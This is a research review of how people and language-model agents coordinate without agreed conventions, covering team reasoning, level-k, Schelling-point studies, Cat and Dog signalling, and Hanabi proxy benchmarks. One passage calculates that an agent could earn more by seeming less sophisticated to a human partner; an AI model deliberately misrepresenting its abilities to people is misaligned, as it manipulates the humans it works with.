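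Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis treat items on the right as focal when a board is symmetrical. If that board had two natural answers, the Israelis' 74% match rate means that about 85% of them gave the same one. An agent that had learned this habit would match about 85% of the Israelis but only about half of the Chinese players.

Mizrahi and colleagues also sorted players by how often they used each rule. The largest group of Chinese players (47%) put closeness first, while the largest group of Israelis (37%) put equality first. A team reasoner who knew that both players wanted to match would still need to know which rule her partner was likely to notice. The researchers paired people only within their own group, so the results don't show how often an Israeli and a Chinese player would match.

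### Whether feeling close to a partner helps

Team reasoning, unlike level-k, requires the person to identify with the group. If this matters in practice, people should coordinate better with partners they feel close to.

In their laboratory experiment, Thom and colleagues asked participants to bring a friend, then had 102 people play the card games with that friend and 110 with a stranger. On a seven-point scale of overlapping circles, friends rated their closeness at 4.5 on average and strangers at 2.2. But friends did no better at the games, matching on 4.6 of 20 sets of cards while strangers matched on 5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

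Closeness correlated weakly with team reasoning among strangers (0.25) and hardly at all among friends (0.07). Friends' choices depended more on whether they thought their partner cared about matching or about winning the most points. These beliefs were inaccurate. Even among friends, a person's rating of her own priorities had no positive relationship with her partner's rating of them.

Thom and colleagues conclude that friends tried to predict each other, whereas strangers who felt some connection may have reasoned as a team. The pattern of choices fitted team reasoning for 21% of friends and 46% of strangers. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the main results, so the contrast deserves some caution. On average, friends and strangers made almost the same number of choices that fitted team reasoning, about ten out of 20.

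The link between closeness and success is therefore indirect. Strangers who felt closer chose more like team reasoners, and pairs who did so matched more often (correlation 0.42). People rated their closeness after playing, so looking for a shared plan may have made them feel closer. Thom and colleagues doubt this, because the same effect should have appeared among friends.

*Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) found no general benefit either. The participants were 308 Swiss Army officer candidates attending a four-week course in two separate intakes. Each saw a photograph of the partner whose choice they had to match, who was either a classmate or someone they had probably never met. There were six games, and a match paid 30 francs in the simplest ones.

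Knowing the partner helped when people had to name any year, but only in the first intake, where the chance that two people gave the same answer rose from 24% to 43% as more of them named the current year. In a game with a three-slice pie where every match paid the same, knowing the partner made people match less often. The white slice at the bottom stood out, and two people matched 52% of the time when thinking of an unfamiliar partner but 40% when thinking of a classmate. Closeness made no clear difference in the other four games.

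The harm may arise because people who know each other have more shared experiences, and so more options that might seem obvious. Gächter and colleagues raised this possibility before running the experiment but did not test it directly. If this is right, a person may find it easier to match an unfamiliar agent on an obvious option than someone she knows.

### Partners who seem more or less sophisticated

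Beliefs about a partner's intelligence matter most when the players prefer to match on different options. Alaoui and colleagues tested this at Universitat Pompeu Fabra. They gave people a test of strategic reasoning, then told the highest scorers that they were "High" and the lowest that they were "Low". The 106 High players and 43 Low players then played games knowing their partner's label.

In the main game, each player had a favourite match, which paid her either 51 or 70 depending on the version. Matching on her partner's favourite paid her 50, and a mismatch paid nothing. The table shows how often players held out for their own favourite:

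| Player and partner | Favourite pays 51 | Favourite pays 70 |
|---|---|---|
| High against High | 54% | 68% |
| High against Low | 35% | 37% |
| Low against Low | 53% | 60% |
| Low against High | 63% | 60% |

High players gave way to Low partners much more often than to each other. Low players' choices did not depend reliably on the partner's label.

Alaoui and colleagues explain this with a model in which thinking takes effort. A player goes back and forth between holding out and giving way, and stops when another step no longer seems worth the effort. Another step could gain her 70 if she is about to give way, but only 50 if she is about to hold out. She is therefore more likely to stop at holding out, and more so the larger her favourite payoff is. A High player believes that a Low partner will stop there first, so she gives way. A Low player doesn't expect to think further than a High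 partner, so she acts on her own conclusion.

The researchers report that mixed pairs coordinated much more often on the Low player's favourite. The benefit is smaller when matches on either player's favourite are counted, so the labels mostly changed which player got the better deal. When the favourite paid 51, mixed pairs would match about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs with the same label. When it paid 70, mixed pairs would match 53% of the time, compared with between 44% and 50% for same-label pairs.

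An agent could do well in this game by seeming less sophisticated. Suppose its favourite match pays 70. If a High player believes the agent is Low, the agent can hold out for that match and earn 0.63 × 70 = 44 on average. If a Low player believes the agent is High, the agent's best choice is to give way, which earns 0.60 × 50 = 30 on average.

The model predicts the opposite advantage in some other games, but the evidence there is weaker. In one game, a player who chose a bold option earned 230 if her partner chose a modest one and 130 if both were bold. The modest partner earned 190 or 220, depending on the version, and two modest players earned 170 each. In the 190 version, for which the model makes no prediction, High players were bold against 35% of Low partners and 19% of High ones. In the 220 version, for which it does make a prediction, the figures were 25% and 23%, and the difference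 was not statistically significant.

In a matching game with an obvious answer, it should hardly matter how sophisticated each player thinks the other is. If both players think of heads first and have no reason to reconsider, it makes no difference which of them could reason further.

### Whether people reason about a machine as they do about a person

All the partners in these experiments were people, though participants may have suspected some of being computers. The evidence on AI partners comes from other kinds of games. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing contest, students chose lower numbers against language models than against other students. If reasoning starts at 50 and each step multiplies the guess by two-thirds, their average guesses correspond to about 1.9 steps against the models and 1.3 against students, so they acted as though the models reasoned somewhat further than people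 do. People also treated an AI differently from a person in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

People can also expect much less of a computer. Few of Bardsley and Ule's players named the best number for the pair when they knew that a computer would choose at random. This suggests that people respond more to what they believe about a particular program than to the fact that it is a program. It is not evidence of a general distrust of machines, because the players had good reason not to name that number.

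There is no direct evidence on the case that matters most to the agent, a one-shot matching game in which a person knows that her partner is an AI. The guessing contest was competitive, players in the prisoner's dilemma could talk, and people in the grid game, where an agent gained from modelling their beliefs about it, could watch the agent move. A direct test would give people the same cards and lists of words, tell half that their partner is a person and half that it is an AI agent, and ask everyone what they expect their partner to choose and whether they think of it as a teammate.

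Until someone runs that test, the assumption that people reason as a team is less secure when their partner is an AI than when it is a human. Team reasoning requires each player to believe that the other identifies with the group. A person might want to cooperate with an agent and still doubt that it sees the two of them as a group.

The results on closeness give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Online participants rated their closeness to an unknown human partner at about 3.2 out of 7 on average. If the correlation of 0.18 between closeness and team reasoning is causal, someone who gave the lowest rating would make about 4.3 choices out of ten that fit the theory, about 12% fewer than the average of 4.9.

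In sets of cards similar to the running example, 39% to 49% of people chose the card with the unique payoff. The nine is the agent's better choice as long as more than 27% of people choose it, so that share would have to fall by 30% to 45% before the agent should switch to a ten. A lack of closeness alone probably wouldn't reduce it that much. But this estimate treats a machine as a very distant person, and someone who thinks the machine can't reason about a shared goal at all may behave quite differently.

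If the person does not think of the agent as a teammate, level-k predicts that she will try to work out what the program will do. Her choice then depends on what she believes about it:

- If she thinks it chooses at random or goes for the largest number, she picks a ten in the four-card game.
- If she thinks it will choose the odd card more than 27% of the time, she chooses the nine.
- If she thinks it has learned to choose as people do, she says "heads" in heads or tails, just as she would with a person.

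She may instead believe that the agent is cleverer than she is and will predict her choice. Like the Low players in Barcelona, she then has no reason to second-guess her first idea. This helps the agent in heads or tails, where it can say "heads" and usually match her. In the four-card game, her first idea may be to pick a ten, but the agent can't tell which ten she picked, however clever it is.

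## How language-model agents coordinate without an agreed convention

A language model learns to continue text, most of it written by people, and picks up their names for things, their tastes and probably the answers to Schelling's puzzles. It can therefore answer "heads" even though its designers gave it no rule to do so and no theory of how its partner reasons. An agent trained by other-play, in contrast, ignores such labels.

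This knowledge could affect a model's choices in several ways. The model might give the answer it would give without a partner. It might predict what its partner will say and copy that, as level-k assumes. Or it might look for a rule that would lead both players to the same answer, as a team reasoner would.

### Habit and strategy

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated habit from strategy by asking 16 models and 301 Americans twelve open questions, such as "name a city". Some simply answered, some tried to give the same answer as a partner, and some tried to give a different one. People had human partners and models had other models. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

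| Pair | Just answering | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| A model and its own copy | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time even when matching was not the goal, which accounts for most of the models' success at matching. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time when they simply answered, 92% when the goal was to match and 93% when the goal was to differ. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed less often when the goal was to match (79%) than when they simply answered (89%).

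Other answers did change with the task. The number 1 made up 5.8% of answers when models could name any positive number, and 78.8% when they had to match a partner. The letter E, the most common in English text, was the fifth most common answer when models could name any letter, and made up half of all answers when they had to match. If the models had expected their partners to answer as if there were no one to match, they would have chosen whatever answer was most common without matching. They seem instead to have looked for a rule, such as "the first number". That resembles team reasoning, but level-k can also explain it if the models were wrong about what an unthinking partner would say. Ballestero and colleagues did not ask the models to guess what that would be.

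Some models were also told that the partner was "another person". This considerably changed what they wrote about the partner but had little effect on how often they agreed with each other. Agreement between models doesn't measure whether their answers moved closer to people's, so an agent's remarks about its human partner are weak evidence that it has adapted to her.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham tasks

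Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the pick, guess and coordinate tasks that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people. They ran 14 lists from each city 90 times each, with the options in three random orders. The table gives the normalised coordination index for people and for two families of large open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The figures for people differ slightly from the original ones.

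| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models again agreed far more than people when simply picking an answer, and gained less from trying to coordinate. In Nottingham, people's index rose by 0.98 from the picking task to the coordination task, compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Models from the same family also have an advantage because they share habits. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of seven models from three families, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people coordinated clearly better in Nottingham.

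The gaps between people and models were largest on lists with an option that most people find obvious. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. People chose money from a list of prizes, while the models most often chose chocolate. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, and the models tended to take whichever came first. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

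Aharon and colleagues also sorted the answers by what made each option stand out. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured options with the others arranged evenly around them, while people used a wider range of cues. In Amsterdam, people who were trying to coordinate shifted towards the only option that lacked a property the others shared, such as Mannheim in a list of capitals. These categories are rough because another language model did the sorting.

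Aharon and colleagues ran two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option, even though the options were in random order. Level-k gives one reason to expect that longer reasoning won't reliably help, since extra steps can't correct a wrong assumption about what an unthinking partner would choose.

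### Agreeing with one another and agreeing with people

Changing the instructions helped more. In the "culture" version of the coordinate task, Aharon and colleagues told the model that it and its partner, a person, were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like. The pooled models then coordinated as well as people or better. They chose Saturday night almost every time, which gave an index of 4.74 out of a possible 5.

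The ordinary instruction described the partner as another language model, while the culture version changed the partner and also mentioned local tastes, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The culture version also misled some models. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, had won the league that year.

The culture instruction did not help with the list that included Florida. When told instead to choose the option least like the others, the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian province, and their index was 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But a model that chooses Ontario never matches a person who chooses Florida, so a high index among models is no evidence that they can coordinate with people.

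Aharon and colleagues came closer to measuring that by pooling the recorded human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the ordinary instructions, the index for coordinating was lower in the pool than among people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture instructions, the drops were 0.09 and 0.49.

These figures put a limit on how well a person and the model would match. Suppose half of the pooled answers came from people. A random pair is then two people a quarter of the time, two copies of the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. In Nottingham, the pooled index was about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Copies of the model must agree at least about as often as chance, which is an index of 1, so the index for a person and the model can be at most

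2 × 1.31 − (2.18 + 1)/2 = 1.03

This is hardly better than guessing at random. With the culture instructions, the limit rises to 1.79, still below the 2.18 that people achieve with each other. The model's answers almost certainly match each other more often than chance, which would make the true figures lower.

### A bargaining game against recorded choices

Aharon and colleagues also tested models in the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board with several discs of different values. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player earns its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it.

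No live human partners took part. The researchers scored each agent against choices that 93 students had made in an earlier study by Mizrahi and colleagues. The table gives total payoffs over ten boards for different players in the blue role:

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Other person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| A rule that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
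| A rule that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

GPT-oss and its partner both scored higher than two people playing together would have. But a one-line rule about distance gave both players even higher scores, so the game gives little reason to think that a language model's broad knowledge was useful. The greedy rule got the highest score for its own side because the recorded players often gave way and could not change their choices in response. A live person who lost points on every board might well stop giving way.

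Using a larger model mainly helped the person it played with. With the ordinary instructions, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-oss both earned about 28.5, but the person earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. More reasoning effort did not improve the pair's total payoff.

### How many steps language models reason

A model that reasons in levels has to stop at the right level for its partner. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, measured this with games in which almost every level up to 10 leads to a different choice. In one game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than her opponent also gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, level-1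 for 68, level-2 for 66, and so on.

When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level, three of the four models made exactly the right choice in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. These models can follow far more steps than people usually take.

The models were much worse at working out the opponent's level themselves. Zhang and Sarkar showed them 30 of the opponent's past choices, which had little randomness. Accuracy stayed above 80% in the game just described, but was between 10% and 18% in an auction and below 3% in a game about dividing a sum. When the opponent was at level 0, the models identified its behaviour correctly but then reasoned several steps too far.

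With people, who mostly reason at low levels, that error would do little harm in heads or tails but could do serious harm when the players prefer to match on different options.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, tested whether models adjust to descriptions of human opponents. They ran five models through 16 versions of the guessing contest, most of which had results from earlier human players. In one version, undergraduates had guessed 36.7 on average and the target was two-thirds of the average, so the winning number was about 24.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came close, averaging about 22. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16, Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 and Llama 4 Maverick 3, so these three guessed as if people reason further than they do.

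The models did respond to the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 27.9 against people with low scores on a test of careful thinking and 8.5 against people with high scores. However, the instructions told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so it may have been imitating a less careful person rather than adjusting to one.

Language models show less sign of adjusting during play. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), groups of four Qwen 2.5 models repeatedly chose how much to pay into a shared pot. People usually pay in less as the rounds go by, but the models' payments stayed level or rose, even in a final round that the instructions had announced. Teo concludes that a model's level depends on its size and stays fixed during a game, unlike that of an agent built to estimate its partner's level. The models came from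 one older family and had at most 32 billion parameters, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Arbitrary signals that seem natural

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models in small games where the right choice is known. One was Cat and Dog, the game with the pet and the light, with new payoffs. To show Bob the animal, Alice now has to remove a wall, which subtracts 5 points instead of 3, and Bob gets half a point instead of 1 if he stops. Using the light still loses no points, and Alice can still end the game for 1 point. A correct guess still gains the pair 10 points, and a wrong guess loses them 10.

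Removing the wall therefore earns 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose Alice uses the light instead, and Bob guesses its meaning correctly with probability *p*. Signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 3/4. Without a convention, *p* is 1/2 and signalling earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall and take the certain 5.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim to do well with them. Many signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and called "light on = dog" the "natural convention". Each model had a reason for its choice, but neither could tell from that reason what the other would think.

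Some models had no usable convention of their own. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time under the ordinary instructions. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise always turned on the light. It apparently relied on the copy to understand the signal, even though the signal was the same for both animals.

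Hayler and colleagues found no simple relationship between ability and success. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played correctly, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often relied on a convention that it wrongly treated as shared with its partner. Claude Opus 5 improved with more effort, removing the wall 0% of the time at low effort and 74% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

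Familiar words can also suggest a different choice than the payoffs do. In another game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the lever with the arrow in all six attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would work if both players used it, but choosing between the rules is itself a coordination problem, which knowing what the words mean does not solve.

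### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that independent developers agree to put in their agents' instructions. The version they wrote by hand tells the agent to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace its planned signal, or whether two similar players could swap roles. This is close to other-play written as an instruction, with the agent looking for the symmetries itself.

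In Cat and Dog, the principles worked completely for models that chose their moves directly. When four models were tested in every pairing, all of them took the safe option and earned 5 in every game. The principles also helped models that wrote a program for both roles in advance. Without the principles, these programs averaged 9.75 when the same program played both roles and −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. With the principles, the average with other models' programs rose to 4.46. Across nine games, direct players failed less often in six with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2.

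The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can try a signal, see what happens and keep the meaning that works. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of a possible 100 without the principles, but with the principles they took the safe option every time and earned 50.

Hayler and colleagues also used a language model to search for better principles. The principles it found were about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten ones. An agent following them should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and avoid those that work only if its partner infers one unstated reason. The new principles worked better than the handwritten ones when Grok 4.1 Fast played with itself, but neither set raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

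The partners in all these games were other models, and a human stranger has not agreed to any written principles. The safe option in Cat and Dog should still work with her, because she only has to name the animal she sees. There is also some evidence that models understand human hints. In a card game where one player shows a card to indicate which of the other's cards is the target, models that chose their moves directly scored as well as people had in earlier research. They used the same kinds of inference, including working out what a hint must mean when it does not resemble the target, but occasionally made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make.

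How people play may depend on what they think of the machine. Results from two games, neither of them a matching game, differ. Students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study changed their guesses when they faced language models, but HSE University reports that people in a tournament called "The Election Race" did not significantly change their strategies between human and AI opponents.

The handwritten principles would work badly for an agent playing heads or tails. Swapping "heads" and "tails" doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that applied the test literally would reject both as arbitrary and have to pick at random, even if its first answer would have been "heads".

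## Choosing between the models when the partner's reasoning is unknown

An agent that can't tell how a stranger reasons still has to choose a card. It can work out the payoff of each card with each kind of person, then calculate how common each kind must be for a given card to have the highest expected payoff.

### What a wrong assumption costs

The table shows the agent's average payoff in the running example, with cards of 10, 10, 10 and 9.

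| The agent assumes | The person reasons as a team | The person uses level-k with a random level-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Team reasoning, and chooses the nine | 9 | 0 |
| Level-k, and picks a ten | 0 | 10/3, or about 3.33 |

These figures and the break-even points below come from calculations based on the rules of the game and published data on people's choices, not from tests with an agent.

The agent earns nothing if it assumes the wrong model of its partner, but it earns more from correctly assuming one model than the other. If the designer thinks both kinds of person are equally likely, the agent should choose the nine, which earns 4.5 on average, compared with 1.67 for a ten.

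If a share *q* of people choose the nine and the rest spread evenly over the tens, the nine and a ten give the agent the same expected payoff when *q* is 10/37, or about 27%. This is the same threshold as for a level-1 player. *q* includes everyone who chooses the nine, whatever their reason. In a cognitive hierarchy with *τ* = 1.5, about 5.6% of people choose it by chance. If everyone who doesn't reason as a team fits that model, the agent should choose the nine once about 23% of people do reason as a team.

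A designer with no estimate of *q* might prefer a guaranteed average payoff. If the agent chooses the nine with probability 10/37 and otherwise picks a ten, it earns 90/37, or about 2.43, on average with either kind of person. No other rule guarantees more. But if team reasoning is common, the agent earns more by always choosing the nine. It averages 3.6 when 40% of people choose the nine.

At the break-even point, both cards earn 2.43, so a slightly better estimate of *q* would barely raise the agent's earnings. But if the agent knew how each person reasons, it could earn 9 from 27% of people and 3.33 from the rest, an average of 4.86, or twice as much.

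### Five options in Nottingham

The break-even share falls as the number of equal cards grows, because two players choosing among them are less likely to match. If *n* cards pay *x* and one pays *y*, the share is *x*/(*x* + *ny*). For four tens and a nine, it is 10/46, or about 22%.

Bardsley and colleagues found that 23.9% of choices in their Nottingham number tasks, which had five options, were for the option that was best for the team. If a partner picks the nine at that rate, an agent facing four tens and a nine can expect 9 × 0.239 = 2.15 from choosing the nine and 10 × 0.761/4 = 1.90 from choosing a ten. The nine is therefore only slightly better, and a ten would be better at the same rate if there were only three tens.

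This margin is too small to rely on. Most choices of the team's best option came from eight of the 44 people. Because the average depends on so few people, its standard error is about five percentage points, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 35%.

The calculation also assumes that people who choose a ten spread evenly across the tens, which may be false if the agent and the person see the cards in the same order. If people who choose a ten match one another 32.5% of the time, which is 30% more often than the 25% expected by chance, an agent that chooses among the tens as they do earns 10 × 0.761 × 0.325 = 2.47, and the ten becomes the better choice. A 13% improvement over chance would make the two choices equal. An agent that knows the most popular ten can do at least as well by choosing it, because among people who choose a ten, the share who choose the most popular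 one is never smaller than the chance that two of them match.

### Agents that hold both models

An agent could consider both theories and use a person's behaviour to decide between them. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) built a model that does this. It combines joint planning, for which they cite Sugden's work on team reasoning, with the repeated best responses of level-k. For example, one player may respond to two others she thinks are working as a team.

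An observer starts with a probability for each description *H* of how a player reasons, then updates it by Bayes' rule as the player acts:

P(*H* | actions) ∝ P(*H*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *H*) × P(*a*₂ | *s*₂, *H*) × …

Here *a*₁ is the player's first action and *s*₁ is the situation in which she took it. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × its value to a player who fits the description). The observer expects random behaviour if *β* is zero and no mistakes if it is very large.

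Shum and colleagues showed 37 Americans nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to the hunter who caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, but at least two hunters had to reach it together and share the reward. The participants watched a few moves at a time, judged who was cooperating with whom, and predicted the next moves. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' above 0.7, and a model limited to level-k did worse.

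The participants watched the hunters rather than playing themselves, so the experiment is direct evidence of how people interpret others but only indirect evidence of how they choose. In one scene, the participants inferred cooperation sooner than the model did. Shum and colleagues brought the model closer to the participants' judgement by raising its initial probability of cooperation, so people may expect teamwork before they have seen much sign of it.

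The same kind of update works in the four-card game if the agent meets the same person more than once. Suppose the agent starts with a 20% probability that she reasons as a team, close to the eight in 44 from Nottingham. Suppose also that team reasoners choose the nine 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 5.6% of the time. If she chooses the nine in the first round, the probability that she reasons as a team becomes

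(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.056) = 0.80

Before that round, the agent expected her to choose the nine 22% of the time, so its better choice was a ten. It now expects her to choose the nine 73% of the time, which gives the nine an expected payoff of 6.6 and a ten 0.9. If she had picked a ten, the agent's probability that she uses team reasoning would have fallen to about 3%.

One observation can therefore reverse the agent's best choice, but in a single simultaneous choice the agent sees her card only after choosing its own. Until then it cannot update the probability of each description, so an agent that holds both models must use its initial guess in the break-even calculation.

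An agent that has watched a person play other games should be careful about using those games to choose between the models. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden found that most of their students fitted team reasoning in some games and level-k in others, depending on the payoffs. A person's choices under one set of payoffs may therefore be a poor guide to how they will reason under another.

### Learning from people instead of assuming a theory

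The initial guess has to come from data on other people, so a designer might ask why the agent needs a theory when it could learn directly from records of human play.

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) took an early step in this direction by using data to choose between theories. The data came from a game about a butcher and a baker. If both try to make hot dogs on a day when the price is high, each earns 1.10. Either can earn 1 for certain by working alone, but a merchant who tries to make hot dogs without the other earns nothing. On such a day, trying pays only if the other merchant will join in with a probability of at least 1/1.10, or about 91%. The experimenters varied what each merchant knew about the other's knowledge of the price.

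Krafft and colleagues explained the choices with common *p*-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge. Two players have common *p*-belief in a fact if each gives the fact a probability of at least *p*, each gives a probability of at least *p* to both of them believing it to that degree, and so on without end. In the model that fitted best, the probability that a person tries to coordinate equals the highest *p* for which she thinks the two players have common *p*-belief.

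That model fitted better than level-k mainly because of two conditions. In one, the baker knew that the butcher knew the price, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew it. In the other, the butcher did know this, but didn't know that the baker knew that he knew the price. The second condition adds a step of mutual knowledge, yet people tried to coordinate about equally often in both. Krafft and colleagues found no version of step-by-step reasoning that reproduced this similarity and also predicted the other conditions well.

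Krafft and colleagues then simulated an agent that chose the best response to this model of people, using the recorded human choices as its partner. The agent did well whether the risk of trying to coordinate was small or large, while two simpler rules each did well in only one of these cases. But they had only four conditions to fit and no separate test data, and they chose some of the model's settings to improve the fit. They describe the results as only suggestive.

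Later researchers gave up explaining people's choices and trained agents with imitations of them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, did this for the cooking game *Overcooked*. Their method, GAMMA, has three steps:

1. A neural network compresses each record of play into a short list of numbers that represents the player's style, and learns to reproduce the player's actions from it.
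2. The network generates new partners from new lists of numbers, including styles that lie between those in the records.
3. The agent trains by trial and error with a new partner in every game.

The records can come from people, artificial agents or both. If the designer has little human data, the method can generate most of its partners near the average human style. In tests with real people, GAMMA improved on earlier methods whether it used human or simulated data. Contrary to earlier published results, Liang and colleagues also found that human data worked better than simulated partners, especially in their most complex kitchen.

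This approach doesn't require knowing whether a cook thinks in terms of "we" or predicts her partner, but it assumes that the people an agent will meet resemble those in the records, or at least behave in ways that fall between theirs.

Others think collecting human data for every task and team is too expensive. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an agent without any human data, partly by rewarding it for actions that helped its teammates make useful moves. In a kitchen that required a long chain of handovers, teams of one person and one agent averaged 251 points with this method and 174 with GAMMA. In a different kitchen, teams of two people and one agent averaged 479 and 423. The other four comparisons with GAMMA showed no significant advantage. Each condition had only ten people or ten pairs, and the version of GAMMA tested had learned from simulated partners,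 so the study doesn't show that an agent can do without human data where such data exist.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The most direct comparison of methods with and without human data uses Hanabi, a card game with limited hints. For their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games collected from hanab.live, but released only 3,079 games for others to learn from. They keep the proxies on their own server and allow each entrant one run of 1,000 games, so that nobody can train an agent on the test.

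Neural networks trained only to copy the human moves in the full collection learned what people do in familiar positions but went wrong in unfamiliar ones. They scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with themselves and in 66% to 76% of three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore let the networks practise by trial and error, with a penalty for moving away from their original, human-like choices. The resulting proxies scored zero in at most 0.34% of games.

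The table gives average scores with the proxies, out of 25. "Released" means the small public set of human games, and "all" means the full collection.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to an imitator | All | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | Released | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Training with many self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
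| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then practice with a penalty | Released | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | Released | 2.12 | 3.31 |

With 1,858 released two-player games, the best method that used human data scored 1.63 points less than off-belief learning, which used none. With the full collection, the same kind of method scored 1.55 points more than off-belief learning. So the better approach in Hanabi depends on how much data the designer has. However, the second comparison is biased towards human data, because the agent trained with an imitator built from the same games as the proxies.

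The agent that best-responds to an imitator is close to a level-1 player whose level-0 is a record of real people. It doesn't allow for people who adapt to it. That did little harm in this test because the proxies can react within a game but don't learn between games.

The challenge's results also show that an agent can predict people well and still coordinate poorly with them. Among the methods that used the released games or no games, pure imitation best predicted human moves in two-player games but had the lowest score. Off-belief learning predicted people's moves less accurately but scored ten times as high. An agent that predicts most moves correctly can still lose all its points in a position its partner would not have reached with another person.

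Other-play averaged 13.91, but half its two-player games scored 19 or more. The average is lower because a game scores zero if the players make three mistakes. Off-belief learning's median was 22, only a point above its average, which is probably the more important result for a designer who wants to avoid disasters.

The DeepSeek-R1 result comes from only 100 games and an early reasoning model. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that later models, such as OpenAI's o3, reached about the lower quartile of human scores when they played with copies of themselves. Like other self-play results, this doesn't show how well the models would play with a person.

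### Whether the proxies resemble the people an agent will meet

In two-player games, the proxies' most likely move matched the person's move 63% of the time, and their two most likely moves included it 82% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information when they played cards. But Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with live people, which they consider the ultimate test.

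The players in the data are also unusual strangers, because all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques for reading hints. Players combine the techniques in different ways, but two who have never met still have much in common. An agent that learns from these games therefore learns conventions that someone who plays Hanabi at home may never have heard of.

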